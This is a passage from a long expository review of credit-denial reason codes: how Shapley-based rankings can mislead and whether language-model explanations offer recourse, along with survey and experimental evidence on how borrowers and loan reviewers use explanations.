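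But correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. Suppose the applicant needed a reduction of 3.5 to get the loan. Correcting utilization would be enough, but clearing up the delinquency alone or removing the inquiries alone would not. If the credit bureau had recorded the wrong card balance, the applicant could have gotten the loan by disputing it, but the notice would have given them no reason to check the balance.

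A four-reason notice would name all the factors in this example. Models with dozens of inputs have the same problem further down the list.

Ranking factors by what happens when the lender corrects each one alone can also leave out the main cause of a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a model that applies a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so both factors score zero and the notice omits the penalty.

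If the penalty is 4 in both cases, the Shapley values are identical:

| | Penalty applies only if both factors are bad | Penalty applies if either factor is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each factor | 2 | 2 |
| Reduction from correcting one factor | 4 | 0 |
| Reduction from correcting both factors | 4 | 4 |

The applicant needs to fix only one factor in the first case but both in the second, and a contribution breakdown shows 2 and 2 either way. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who ranks reasons by Shapley value has to justify letting shares of a joint effect decide what the applicant learns, and that Regulation B doesn't settle the question. They don't offer a replacement rule. Adding a few words, such as "correcting either of these would be enough", would solve the problem in this example, but a standard reason code names one factor at a time.

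### Two inputs with the same information

A related problem arises when two inputs record the same fact. To analyse it, Sudjianto and Burakov ask how much an input adds to what a lender could work out from the rest of the file. For input *j* in a credit record *x*, they define this as

$$W_j(x)=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x_{-j})$$

where *x*₋ⱼ is the record without that input and logit means log-odds. Suppose people with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and adding an applicant's card information raises the figure to 20%. The odds go from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4 (that is, 0.1/0.9 to 0.2/0.8), a factor of 2.25. The card information is then worth log 2.25, or about 0.81.

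Now suppose the file contains two indicators of the same delinquency, and each can be inferred from the other. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other provides the same information, so both get a value of zero even though the delinquency may be the strongest warning in the file. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the indicators can be added. The first one added gets the full value and the second gets none, so each averages half.

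Sudjianto and Burakov prove that removing inputs one at a time can also overstate the total. Suppose there are two independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the risk of default depends only on whether their values differ. Neither input alone helps predict default, so removing either one destroys all the information. Each input therefore gets credit for the whole, and the credits add up to twice the correct total. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be removed again gives each input half.

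So when two items contribute equally, they can be one fact recorded twice, or two facts that are informative only together. A reader might mistake two moderate contributions for two independent confirmations. That mistake would be worse with two intelligence reports from the same origin than with two entries in a credit file.

This result concerns evidence about default, and a fitted model can treat duplicates differently. If two inputs in a scorecard are identical, the weight can be split between them in any way without changing the predictions. One lender's model might put all the weight on the first input and another's might split it equally, so their contribution breakdowns would differ even though each was faithful to its model. Grouping the inputs avoids this problem, but only if the lender knows that they overlap, and their names may not show it.

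### How often a listed reason could reverse the refusal

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often lists of reasons offer recourse. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four reasons for each applicant the models refused. Their methods for producing these lists included SHAP, widely used software based on Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a particular applicant.

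For each refused person, they then tried every possible change to each input, one input at a time. They ruled out impossible changes, such as getting younger, and carried through automatic consequences, such as ageing while an account gets older. An input counted as responsive if at least one change to it reversed the refusal. These are the results for SHAP, as shares of all refused applicants:

| Data and model | Could reverse the refusal by changing one input | SHAP's list included such an input |
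|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity data, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| FICO home-equity data, boosted trees | 25.3% | 17.7% |
| German credit data, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| German credit data, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Credit data, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% |
| Give Me Credit data, boosted trees | 76.0% | 56.7% |

LIME did much worse than SHAP on the FICO data, at about 7% for both models, and its results elsewhere were mixed.

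SHAP causes only part of this problem. In the first row, 77.3% of refused applicants got a list with no responsive input, but 59% of refused applicants could not have gained approval by changing any single input. This group includes the 36.8% who needed to change two or more inputs at once and the 22.2% who could not have reversed the refusal by any change. No ranking method could have helped them with a list of separate reasons. Among applicants who could have gained approval by changing one input, SHAP's list included such an input for slightly more than half.

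Ranking failed most clearly on the German data, where most applicants had a route to approval but SHAP almost never listed it. Applicants could change only 9 of the 36 inputs. Cheon and colleagues tried dropping the unchangeable inputs before ranking. For logistic regression, this raised the share of useful lists from zero to 34.9%, still less than half of what was possible.

These figures don't translate directly into failure rates for real notices. An applicant might act on all four reasons together, which the test didn't cover, and lenders group related inputs before they print a reason. But the test excluded only impossible changes and still counted those that applicants couldn't afford, so fewer people would have had recourse in practice.

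Cheon and colleagues recommend listing the inputs that are most likely to reverse the decision if changed. Every input on such a list is responsive by design, but under the first model in the table only 41% of refused applicants would receive a list. The list seems a good supplement to the principal reasons, but substituting it for them would conflict with the duty to disclose the actual reasons and leave out the unchangeable factors that matter for detecting discrimination.

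### Missing directions and amounts

Listing a responsive input may still not be enough, because Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without saying in which direction or by how much it would need to change. Cheon and colleagues examined this in a further test, using boosted trees trained on a version of the Give Me Credit data that kept exact values. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% or at anything below about 50%, but not at 55%. If this person had paid down their cards steadily and reapplied at 55%, the model would have refused them, even though it would have approved them with more debt.

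For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have reversed the refusal was a drop of at least $581. Barocas and colleagues had used this possibility as an illustration but thought it unrealistic for an actual credit model. A lender can prevent it by constraining the model so that higher income never hurts. Cheon and colleagues show what may happen without that constraint. Fewer than 7% of the lists in this test included any input for which every change past some threshold, in the direction most people would expect, would reverse the refusal.

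Even precise advice can go wrong. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving a little extra won't hurt. With a complicated model, neither is guaranteed, and she has no way to check.

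Günther and colleagues propose that the provider print the limits of the advice alongside it. The advice on their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, this works only as long as the applicant doesn't also open a checking account. Few people would guess that condition, and a list of reasons would never reveal it. They would make providers responsible for spelling out such conditions, since applicants can't be expected to know what a technically correct explanation leaves open. This would make the notice longer and reveal more of the model.

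### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

Language models now write some of the explanations people receive, which adds another way for a true reason to mislead. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested 20 models on refusals under fixed rules, none of which concerned credit. Three sets of rules covered eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four covered access to computer systems. The rules were exact, so a program could work out which changes would reverse each refusal.

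In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a home they could live in. Either fact alone disqualified them. The explanation generated by Gemma-4-12B, a small model, correctly said that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation, but it left out the home. If the family had brought their assets under the limit and reapplied, they would have been denied again because of the home.

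A reason, as used here, is a set of facts that is enough by itself for a refusal. An explanation offers recourse only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. Citing one true reason therefore offers recourse when it is the only reason, or when all the reasons share a fact. In six of the seven rule systems, citing a single correct reason failed to offer recourse in at least 96% of cases where several reasons applied.

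Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations and tested whether checking their truth could identify the ones that offered no recourse. A check's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen explanation that offered recourse above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Checking that the explanation cited a true reason scored 0.93 for the smaller models when a refusal had one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models when it had several.

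Using other language models as judges didn't help when they were asked whether the reasons were correct. Three judges gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of the explanations, and their ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Two of them did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and another judge scored 0.92, but the third scored only 0.67.

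Stronger models mostly closed the gap. These are the shares of refusals with several reasons in which the explanation offered recourse:

| Models | Share of explanations offering recourse |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 frontier models | 92% to 99% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 99%. Four open models improved from 40–77% to 89–99% when they reasoned before answering. Telling a model to name every rule behind the refusal also helped all the open models that had much room to improve. The frontier models were still weaker on refusals with four or more independent reasons, averaging 84%. Arunkumar retested three of them on those refusals with more reasoning effort, and they reached 78%, 88% and 93%.

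These scores are generous, because an explanation passes if *any* change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it doesn't suggest that change. Arunkumar also had 13 of the models, including two frontier ones, write directly to the person, and then applied the exact changes they proposed. Those changes reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases, compared with 37% to 95% on the looser test. The two strongest models were not among the 13.

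Unlike these rules, a credit score allows strength in one area to make up for weakness in another. But lenders also use automatic rules, such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy, and an applicant who fails several of them is in the same position as the family with the house. Arunkumar points out that if more than four reasons each bar approval, a notice can follow the CFPB's guidance on the number of reasons and still offer no recourse.

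Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to evaluate software for explaining credit models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* covers tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. They first published the research in April 2022 and updated it in July 2023, so it describes an earlier generation of products. In April 2026, FinRegLab published its framework for lenders, which grew out of discussions with banks. One check in that framework is to replace the values behind a stated reason with a top applicant's and see whether the score improves. Arunkumar's results suggest adding a stricter check, whether the applicant would then get the loan.

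### Faithful to the model or right about the borrower

None of these tests measures whether the model was right to refuse the applicant. A lender calculates its reasons from the model and the credit record alone, so two people with identical records get identical reasons, even if one would have repaid in full and the other would have defaulted within a year.

Sudjianto and Burakov make a similar distinction mathematically. The 0.81 in the earlier example measures how much the card information changes a borrower's real odds of default, while an input's contribution to a score describes how the model behaves. They show that the two agree if the model's probabilities are correct and the calculation fills in missing inputs by averaging those probabilities over people with the same remaining record. The calculation behind credit notices instead fills in the values of applicants who passed, so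 the two generally differ even when the model's probabilities are correct.

A bad model produces reasons that look as tidy as a good model's. Suppose a model trained on faulty data treated long credit histories as a risk. The software would accurately list "length of credit history" as a reason, and the contributions would still add up exactly to the gap in the score.

Checking whether the reasons look sensible can miss such errors and can also flag reasons that are correct. In the simulation described earlier, the model correctly counted file age against someone with a 24-year-old account, which most readers would have called a mistake. If a faulty model had listed late payments instead, that reason would have seemed sensible.

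A faithful list of reasons can still help someone find an error if they have information that wasn't in the file the model used, as applicants do about their own payments. A loan officer who has only that file has much less to check the reasons against.

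## What surveys and experiments show about borrowers

Applicants can compare a lender's reasons with what they know about themselves, but this helps only if they read, understand and act on the reasons. There is surprisingly little direct evidence on whether they do, given how old the law is. Most studies cover people in somewhat different positions, such as borrowers checking their own scores or volunteers imagining a refusal. The results suggest that people are good at finding a wrong fact behind a refusal but much worse at noticing a bad decision rule. They also suggest that seeing the score may change behaviour more than seeing the reasons.

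### What Americans knew in 2004

In 2003 Congress told GAO to find out how well consumers understood credit reporting. For GAO's *Credit Reporting Literacy* (2005), a survey firm telephoned randomly selected adults from late July to early October 2004. It completed 1,578 interviews, a response rate of 48%. About 60% of respondents had seen their credit report, and about a third had obtained their score. Most knew they could dispute errors, but many didn't know that using all their available credit could lower their score. A standard reason code covers this, so a denial notice in 2004 could have taught many people about it.

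GAO didn't ask about adverse action notices. It did ask people who had seen their credit report whether they had ordered the latest one because of an adverse action, and its tables give separate results for those who said yes. These are four of the comparisons in GAO's *Credit Reporting Literacy Survey Data*, with standard errors in brackets:

| Question and answer | Ordered a report because of an adverse action | Everyone else who got the question |
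|---|---|---|
| Who ordered your credit report? "I did" (asked of people who had seen one) | 78.3% (4.2) | 48.7% (2.1) |
| Did the disputed information come off your report? "Yes" (asked of people who had disputed something) | 57.1% (7.2) | 72.9% (3.3) |
| Which government agency would you complain to about a credit bureau? "Federal Trade Commission" (asked of everyone) | 2.6% (1.5) | 6.0% (0.7) |
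| The same question, "Don't know" | 57.9% (5.2) | 62.8% (1.5) |

In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission handled complaints about credit bureaus, but hardly any of GAO's survey respondents named it. Those who had ordered a credit report after an adverse action were no more likely to name it than the rest and may have been less likely, though the gap is only about twice its standard error. The gap between the two groups in "don't know" answers could easily be chance. Almost a quarter of all respondents named the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation. The adverse action notice may not have helped, because it names the agency that supervises the lender, which need not be the one that handles complaints about credit bureaus.

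The results on disputes are more encouraging. GAO's averages imply that people who had ordered a report because of an adverse action were only 8 or 9% of the sample but nearly a quarter of those who had disputed an entry. Since 18% of all respondents had disputed an entry, roughly half of the adverse-action group must have done so, compared with about 15% of everyone else. These are rough estimates from rounded numbers, but the difference is too large for rounding to explain.

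The tables don't establish that the notices caused the disputes. The adverse-action group contains only people who went on to order a report. Anyone who threw the letter away is counted in the other column, so the tables don't show what share of refused applicants dispute anything. An error in the file may also have caused both the refusal and the dispute. Even if the letter did prompt people to act, they may have been responding to the FCRA's offer of a free report and not to the reasons.

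The adverse-action group also had less success with its disputes. GAO found that 36% of those in the group who had disputed information said it stayed on their report, compared with 19% of other people who had disputed something. Refused applicants may more often dispute debts that are really theirs, or their errors may be harder to prove. Among victims of identity theft, who presumably had real errors to correct, 48% said the information stayed, so a failed dispute is weak evidence that the entry was accurate.

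In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024), 44% of respondents who managed to check their reports said they found at least one error. For 27% the error concerned a debt, which is the kind most likely to matter to a lender. Respondents who found errors had trouble disputing them. The survey was not limited to people who had been refused credit, and the figures depend on what respondents considered an error. But they suggest that the 1976 law's aim of helping applicants correct errors is still relevant.

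### What lenders think their customers understand

The only survey here that directly covers reason codes was of lenders. VantageScore surveyed 200 of them in 2014, and only 10% said their customers "understand reason codes well", according to CNNMoney. More than three quarters worried that consumers didn't understand the notices. Almost half said unclear communication was frustrating their customers, and about a third said plainer language would help. Only 10% translated the notices into Spanish.

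VantageScore sells credit scores and had launched its reason-code lookup site the year before, so it had an interest in finding that people needed help. It responded to the survey by translating the site into Spanish and making a video. Lenders are also guessing at what their customers think, and they hear mostly from those who call because they are confused. Still, lenders had no obvious motive to criticize their own letters, and strikingly few defended them.

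The wording gives borrowers some reason for doubt. Code 39 read "Your worst bankcard or revolving account status is delinquent or derogatory." CNNMoney explained that this meant the report showed an account with a payment at least 30 days late. Another code cited too many "inquiries", and many applicants will not know that these are lenders' credit checks. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports a similar criticism from other analysts, who argue that the notices seldom give consumers anything they can use.

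### An experiment with 406,994 student borrowers

Much better evidence comes from a field experiment on people who saw their reason codes without applying for anything. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) studied 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student-loan company. In June 2015 the company added a page to its website where every customer could log in and see their FICO score, a dial with the range of possible scores, and two reason codes.

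The experiment randomly assigned about 90% of customers to get emails saying that their updated score was available, and the other 10% got none. Most of the emailed group received one every quarter for two years, while 37,393 people stopped getting them after three quarters. For privacy reasons, the emails contained neither the score nor the reason codes, so customers had to log in to see either.

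Fewer than half of the customers who were sent emails opened even one in the first year. About 12% of the customers who weren't sent emails looked at the page that year. Sending emails raised the share of customers who viewed it by 8.1 percentage points in the first year and by 12.4 points by the end of the second.

Even so, the emails reduced late payments. After a year, 17.5% of customers who got no emails had been at least 30 days late on at least one account in the previous six months. The figure was 0.73 percentage points lower for those who got the quarterly emails (standard error 0.21), a relative fall of about 4%. Their average FICO score rose by 0.67 points.

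These averages include everyone who ignored the emails. To estimate the effect on people who looked at the page because of them, Homonoff and colleagues scale up the result by the increase in viewing. If emails brought 8.1 customers in every hundred to the page and prevented 0.73 late payers per hundred, then the fall among those 8.1 was

$$\frac{0.73}{8.1}\approx 0.09,$$

or 9.0 percentage points (standard error 2.6). The same calculation gives a rise of 8.2 points in their FICO scores. That is a lot for one web page, since removing a bankruptcy from someone's record raises the score by about 10 to 15 points.

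The scaling works only if the emails affected payments solely by getting people to look at the page. If the emails also reminded some people to pay a bill, the 9.0 is too high. Homonoff and colleagues checked for a reminder effect in two ways. Some customers' emails had extra text about the cost of a low score, or about peers who were building good credit, and neither addition made a difference. Customers who stopped getting emails also did not do significantly worse a year later than those who kept getting them. But the effect on late payments in the discontinued group was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so this comparison is only mildly reassuring. The first few emails could still have acted as reminders.

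The effect also varied with customers' starting scores. Late payments fell by 3.2 points among customers who started with scores between 600 and 638, compared with an average of 0.4 points for everyone else. Lenders often use 620 as a cutoff, so a small improvement could decide these customers' applications. Customers with even lower scores, who had more accounts at least 90 days overdue, benefited much less. The overall fall in late payments was largest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, though the gain in scores held up better.

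### The score or the reasons?

Everyone who saw the score also saw the two reason codes, so the experiment couldn't cleanly separate their effects. Homonoff and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. At the start, 34% of customers had a code about late payments, and 30% had only codes that didn't directly imply an action, such as "length of time accounts have been established". If the codes caused the improvement, the emails should have helped mainly the customers with a code about late payments.

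The results are in that direction but very imprecise:

| Code on the customer's page at the start | Fall in late payments, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A code about late payments | 1.10 |
| No code about late payments | 0.55 |
| A code suggesting some action | 0.87 |
| No code suggesting an action | 0.41 |

The effect was twice as large for people with a late-payment code, but the difference of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.52, so the true difference could be zero or more than twice the estimate. The difference for codes suggesting an action is nearly as uncertain, at 0.46 with a standard error of 0.37. Customers without a late-payment code clearly improved too, so that code can't be the whole explanation. For customers with no actionable code, the improvement is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

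Even a precise difference would be hard to interpret, because Sallie Mae didn't assign the codes at random. People with a late-payment code had more late payments, so they had more room to improve. Homonoff and colleagues conclude that the codes weren't the only part of the page that mattered, but they don't rule out that the codes had an effect of their own. That seems right. The experiment shows that a page containing reason codes changed behaviour, but not that the codes themselves caused the change.

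A follow-up survey suggests that the emails reduced late payments partly by teaching people their credit score. Sallie Mae surveyed its customers about credit in June 2016, and 3,511 replied, under 1% of those asked. Among respondents who hadn't received emails, 51.5% knew roughly what their score was. The emails raised this by 7.1 percentage points (standard error 2.7) and reduced the share who overestimated their score by 3.4 percentage points (standard error 1.7). By a rough calculation, Homonoff and colleagues attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in late payments to people knowing their score better.

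By contrast, the emails had no detectable effect on whether people could say which actions help or hurt their credit. More than 90% of the customers without emails already got nearly every one of these questions right. Customers knew they should pay on time, so the emails apparently helped by showing them that they weren't doing as well as they had thought.

This counts somewhat against the Senate's hope that reasons would educate people, but doesn't refute it. The customers who answered had better scores than those who didn't, and in 2004 GAO had found much larger gaps in the public's knowledge. People who don't know that high card balances lower a score have more to learn from a reason code.

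Another trial is consistent with the idea that borrowers respond mainly to bad news about their score. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, sent indebted cardholders several kinds of message, including the sort of cost information US law requires, comparisons with other people, and warnings. According to Homonoff and colleagues' summary, only a warning that drew attention to the person's low credit score affected credit behaviour. If this applies to refused applicants, the score that the FCRA makes some lenders disclose may affect their behaviour more than the reasons ECOA requires.

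Someone who has just been refused a car loan has a much stronger motive to read about their credit than someone who gets a quarterly email. But they may also be angry or embarrassed and throw the letter away. The Sallie Mae results could therefore understate or overstate what a denial notice achieves, and the experiment itself gives no good way to tell which.

### Can people tell when a refusal is wrong?

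Applicants can use a list of reasons to change their behaviour, but they might also use it to challenge a mistake. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether the form of the explanation affects how well people challenge mistakes. They recruited 8,860 adults online for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lending in the UK.

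Participants imagined that they were each of five loan applicants in turn. They saw the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, then had to accept or challenge the decision, and they earned money for correct answers. A simple algorithm built from real credit files had approved one applicant and refused another correctly. It had refused the other three wrongly:

- In one case it had used false data, recording a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have.
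- In another it had relied entirely on a debt-collection account and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low card balances.
- In the last it had failed to take into account an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four types of explanation. The baseline version listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants, but not which items had counted. The version closest to reason codes listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction. Another version combined elements of both, and the fullest also gave the algorithm's exact rule. The table shows the baseline result and how far each of the other versions differed from it, in percentage points:

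| | All available data | Factors that counted | Combination | Combination plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
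| Said the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

With the list of factors, people had fewer irrelevant items to look through and were slightly more likely to notice false data, in this case a debt-collection account that wasn't theirs. But the list made them worse at noticing flaws in the algorithm's logic. Although they were much better at naming the factor that counted most, they were less likely to object when it counted for far too much.

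When the algorithm had correctly refused someone, 94% of the baseline group accepted the refusal, about the same as in the other groups. So the extra information seems to have made people more willing to accept bad decisions in particular.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see how an algorithm works start checking whether it followed its rule and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. This fits well with the finding that adding the exact rule to the combined explanation lowered the share who challenged the refusal based on one factor from 71% to 59%. But the experiment wasn't designed to test why this happened, and information overload might explain part of it.

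The fall in overall accuracy shouldn't be generalized to all reason codes, because it depends on the mix of cases, and two of the three errors here were errors of logic. On wrong refusals, the list of factors would do better only if bad data caused more than about four in five of them. Participants also had the true facts on the screen beside the explanation, whereas an actual applicant might have to remember whether a bill from two years ago went to collections. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether a list of factors is better than no explanation.

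The study does show, rather convincingly, that asking people whether they are satisfied is a poor way to evaluate an explanation. The people who saw the exact rule were the most likely to say they had enough information, and they made the most mistakes. This is a problem for much of the research on explanations, which measures that kind of satisfaction. It is also a warning about professional reviewers of a model's logic, who are supposed to catch bad reasoning as well as the kind of factual errors that US applicants have a right to dispute in their files.

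### What people say they want to read

Smaller experiments have compared lists of factors with counterfactual explanations, which amount to advice on what to change. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications and reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on factors (p = 0.015). They also understood the AI's output less well with a counterfactual than with no explanation (p = 0.039). Their understanding of the loan itself didn't differ.

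Six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read, and another six called them unclear. This part of the study focused on participants' impressions, so it doesn't establish that they would have made worse use of the advice, but it suggests that replacing principal reasons with recourse would not automatically make notices clearer.

People disagree about which advice is acceptable. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gave each returning participant 34 simulated credit refusals and asked them to choose between two sets of changes that would lead to approval. In nine further cases, an interviewer made the preferred option gradually harder until the participant switched to the other, and treated the switching point as that person's limit. One applicant might be willing to save another $3,000 but refuse a smaller loan, and another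 might feel the reverse. A standard notice cannot account for these differences, which is the problem Barocas and colleagues raised about measuring effort.

Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, tested explanations that tell people what would *not* have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell someone who asked for $70,000 that it would have refused even a $10,000 loan. That alone is discouraging, so their software adds the factor that keeps the outcome the same, such as a poor credit score. People preferred the explanations that included this factor.

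This format might have helped the family in Arunkumar's public-housing case, since "Even if you reduced your savings, your home would still disqualify you" would have spared them a pointless application. But Aryal and Keane measured what people preferred. Given the British results, those preferences are weak evidence for the format until somebody tests whether readers also make better decisions.

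Language models can now write the whole denial letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for an applicant whose estimated risk was 70%, above the limit of 25%. The letter says the main reason was the requested loan term of 48 months, much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It also mentions a low checking-account balance and advises the applicant to ask for a loan closer to 18 months.

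This is far clearer than "length of loan", and in one respect more honest than a reason code, because it tells the applicant whom the lender compared them with. An automatic check found that it reported the model's factors, their direction and their order without error. But the check doesn't show whether a shorter loan would have cut the risk from 70% to 25%. An applicant would reasonably assume that it might, and Arunkumar's tests found that such letters often give advice that doesn't work. The example also provides no evidence about what readers conclude from it.

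### No trial of the notice itself

None of these studies randomised the content of refused applicants' adverse action notices. Researchers have tested many other financial disclosures. Homonoff and colleagues cite a trial in which clearer information about interest costs reduced payday borrowing, and interviews and experiments showing that many people misunderstood the cost disclosures for mortgages. They cite no trial of the adverse action notice, which lenders have had to send since the 1970s. Belton and colleagues write that little is known about how different explanations help consumers contest wrong decisions.

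Regulators know how to do at least the cheaper kind of testing. When the CFPB was considering new notices about attempts to collect payments, it hired a firm to test samples in two rounds of consumer interviews and revised them between rounds to make them easier to understand, according to its *Disclosure Testing Report*. The Federal Reserve concluded from its consumer testing that changing a few words can make a disclosure much clearer, although some content stays difficult even in plain language. This finding makes it harder to defend the rule that lets a lender name a factor without saying whether it was too high or too low.

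A proper trial wouldn't be especially difficult. A lender could randomly vary whether its notices give a direction, an amount or the comparison group, then track who asks for a credit report, disputes an entry, applies again and gets approved. It couldn't refuse to give reasons to a control group, but Regulation B would allow it to choose at random which applicants get the reasons in the notice and which are told only that they can ask for them. If the lender had used a credit score, it would still have to send everyone the key factors behind that score, which would make the comparison less clear. A lender that made decisions from its own data alone could avoid that problem.

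## What experiments show about loan officers and other case reviewers

A loan officer who reviews a scored application must accept or override the model's recommendation. Seeing which factors drove the score could help the officer notice a mistake, or it could make a mistaken score look well supported. In most experiments on this, members of the public played the loan officer, and lists of factors seldom made their decisions more accurate. Two field experiments with professional loan evaluators had better results, though one found a benefit only when the evaluators also had extensive information about the applicant.

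### What counts as a better decision

The main measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. In many lending experiments, participants judge past loans, and they are correct if they approve one that the borrower repaid or refuse one that went into default. Researchers know the outcome only for loans that a lender made, so these test cases leave out the applicants whom lenders refused, the people reason codes are for.

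Researchers also count overrides, because they can't tell from accuracy alone what the person added to the model. An override is right only if the model was wrong. Overreliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and researchers usually report it as a share of the model's errors. Some also record how long each decision took and how confident the person felt.

These measures can move in different directions. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with the score alone, and then a similar batch of 100 with reasons as well. In each batch the model is right about 80 applications and wrong about 20. These are invented results:

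| | Score alone | Score and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong overrides | 16 | 10 |
| Right overrides | 10 | 4 |
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 86% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 74% | 74% |

The reasons prevented six wrong overrides and six right ones, so agreement with the model rose by 12 points and accuracy stayed the same. But the officer now catches only 4 of the model's 20 mistakes, and lenders employ reviewers largely to catch mistakes. The model alone would have scored 80%, so this officer lowers accuracy with or without reasons. Researchers call it "complementary performance" when a person and a model together do better than either alone.

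An officer who agrees with a model's recommendation to refuse a loan might have refused it anyway, so agreement doesn't show that the model influenced the decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance by comparing a person's decisions with and without the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two ways of losing accuracy. People can follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or they can fail to tell which cases to follow it on. Telling an officer that the model is right 80% of the time might fix the first problem. Fixing the second requires information about the particular case, which reasons might supply.

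### Members of the public as loan officers

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) was an early test of this. They recruited 732 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each person to estimate how likely each of 40 borrowers was to default. They trained their model on 206,913 loans made through the online company Lending Club. It used seven factors, including income, credit score and interest rate, and participants saw the same seven and no other information about the borrower.

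Some participants saw no score, 124 saw the model's score alone, and 123 saw the score with a list of the factors that had noticeably raised or lowered it. That list is quite close to a set of reason codes, except that it also included favourable factors. Green and Chen graded each estimate as one minus the squared error, so someone who gave a 90% chance of default to a borrower who did default earned 0.99. People without the model averaged 0.757, people with the score alone averaged 0.802, and the model itself averaged 0.823. Adding the list to the score made no statistically significant difference, either in this experiment or in a parallel one in which 1,156 people judged whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date.

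Changing the order did help. Participants who made their own estimate before seeing the score, and could then revise it, averaged 0.813 in the lending task. The gain over the score alone is small, but it appeared in both tasks.

One result does favour the list. In the lending task, people who saw the list relied on the score more when the score was more accurate, and no other group in either task did this. But in the pretrial task, people who saw the list relied on the score less when it was more accurate, so the lending result looks fragile. The more confident participants did not predict better in any group, and in two of the lending groups they predicted worse.

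Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* repeated the comparison with newer methods. Its 288 participants, most of whom had little lending experience, each decided eight loan applications after eight practice ones. Those who saw a contribution breakdown based on Shapley values were slightly more accurate, but the result (p = 0.035) missed the stricter 0.01 threshold that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The model's stated confidence had a much larger effect. When it was high, the odds that participants agreed with the model more than tripled.

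Counterfactual explanations worked somewhat better, although participants had found them less clear. In an exploratory analysis, they seem to have improved decisions mainly on the applications that the model got wrong. If that result holds up, this is another case, like the British experiment with borrowers, in which people did better with the format they liked less.

A lending pilot also did not find much effect from factor lists. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants, who needed no lending expertise, accepted 62.0% of the AI's wrong recommendations when they got no explanation and 62.5% when they got a list of factors. The figure rose to 70.9% when the explanation was a prediction of how the loan would turn out, mainly because participants became more willing to accept advice not to lend. Participants varied too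 widely for a pilot to establish the size of the effect, but a predicted loss seems to have been more persuasive than a list of factors.

### Whether lending is typical

In other fields, explanations have more often increased overreliance. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared people who had AI explanations with people who had no AI, on two tasks. Lists of factors made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Examples of similar cases worked better, and on average people who had them outperformed both the AI alone and people without it.

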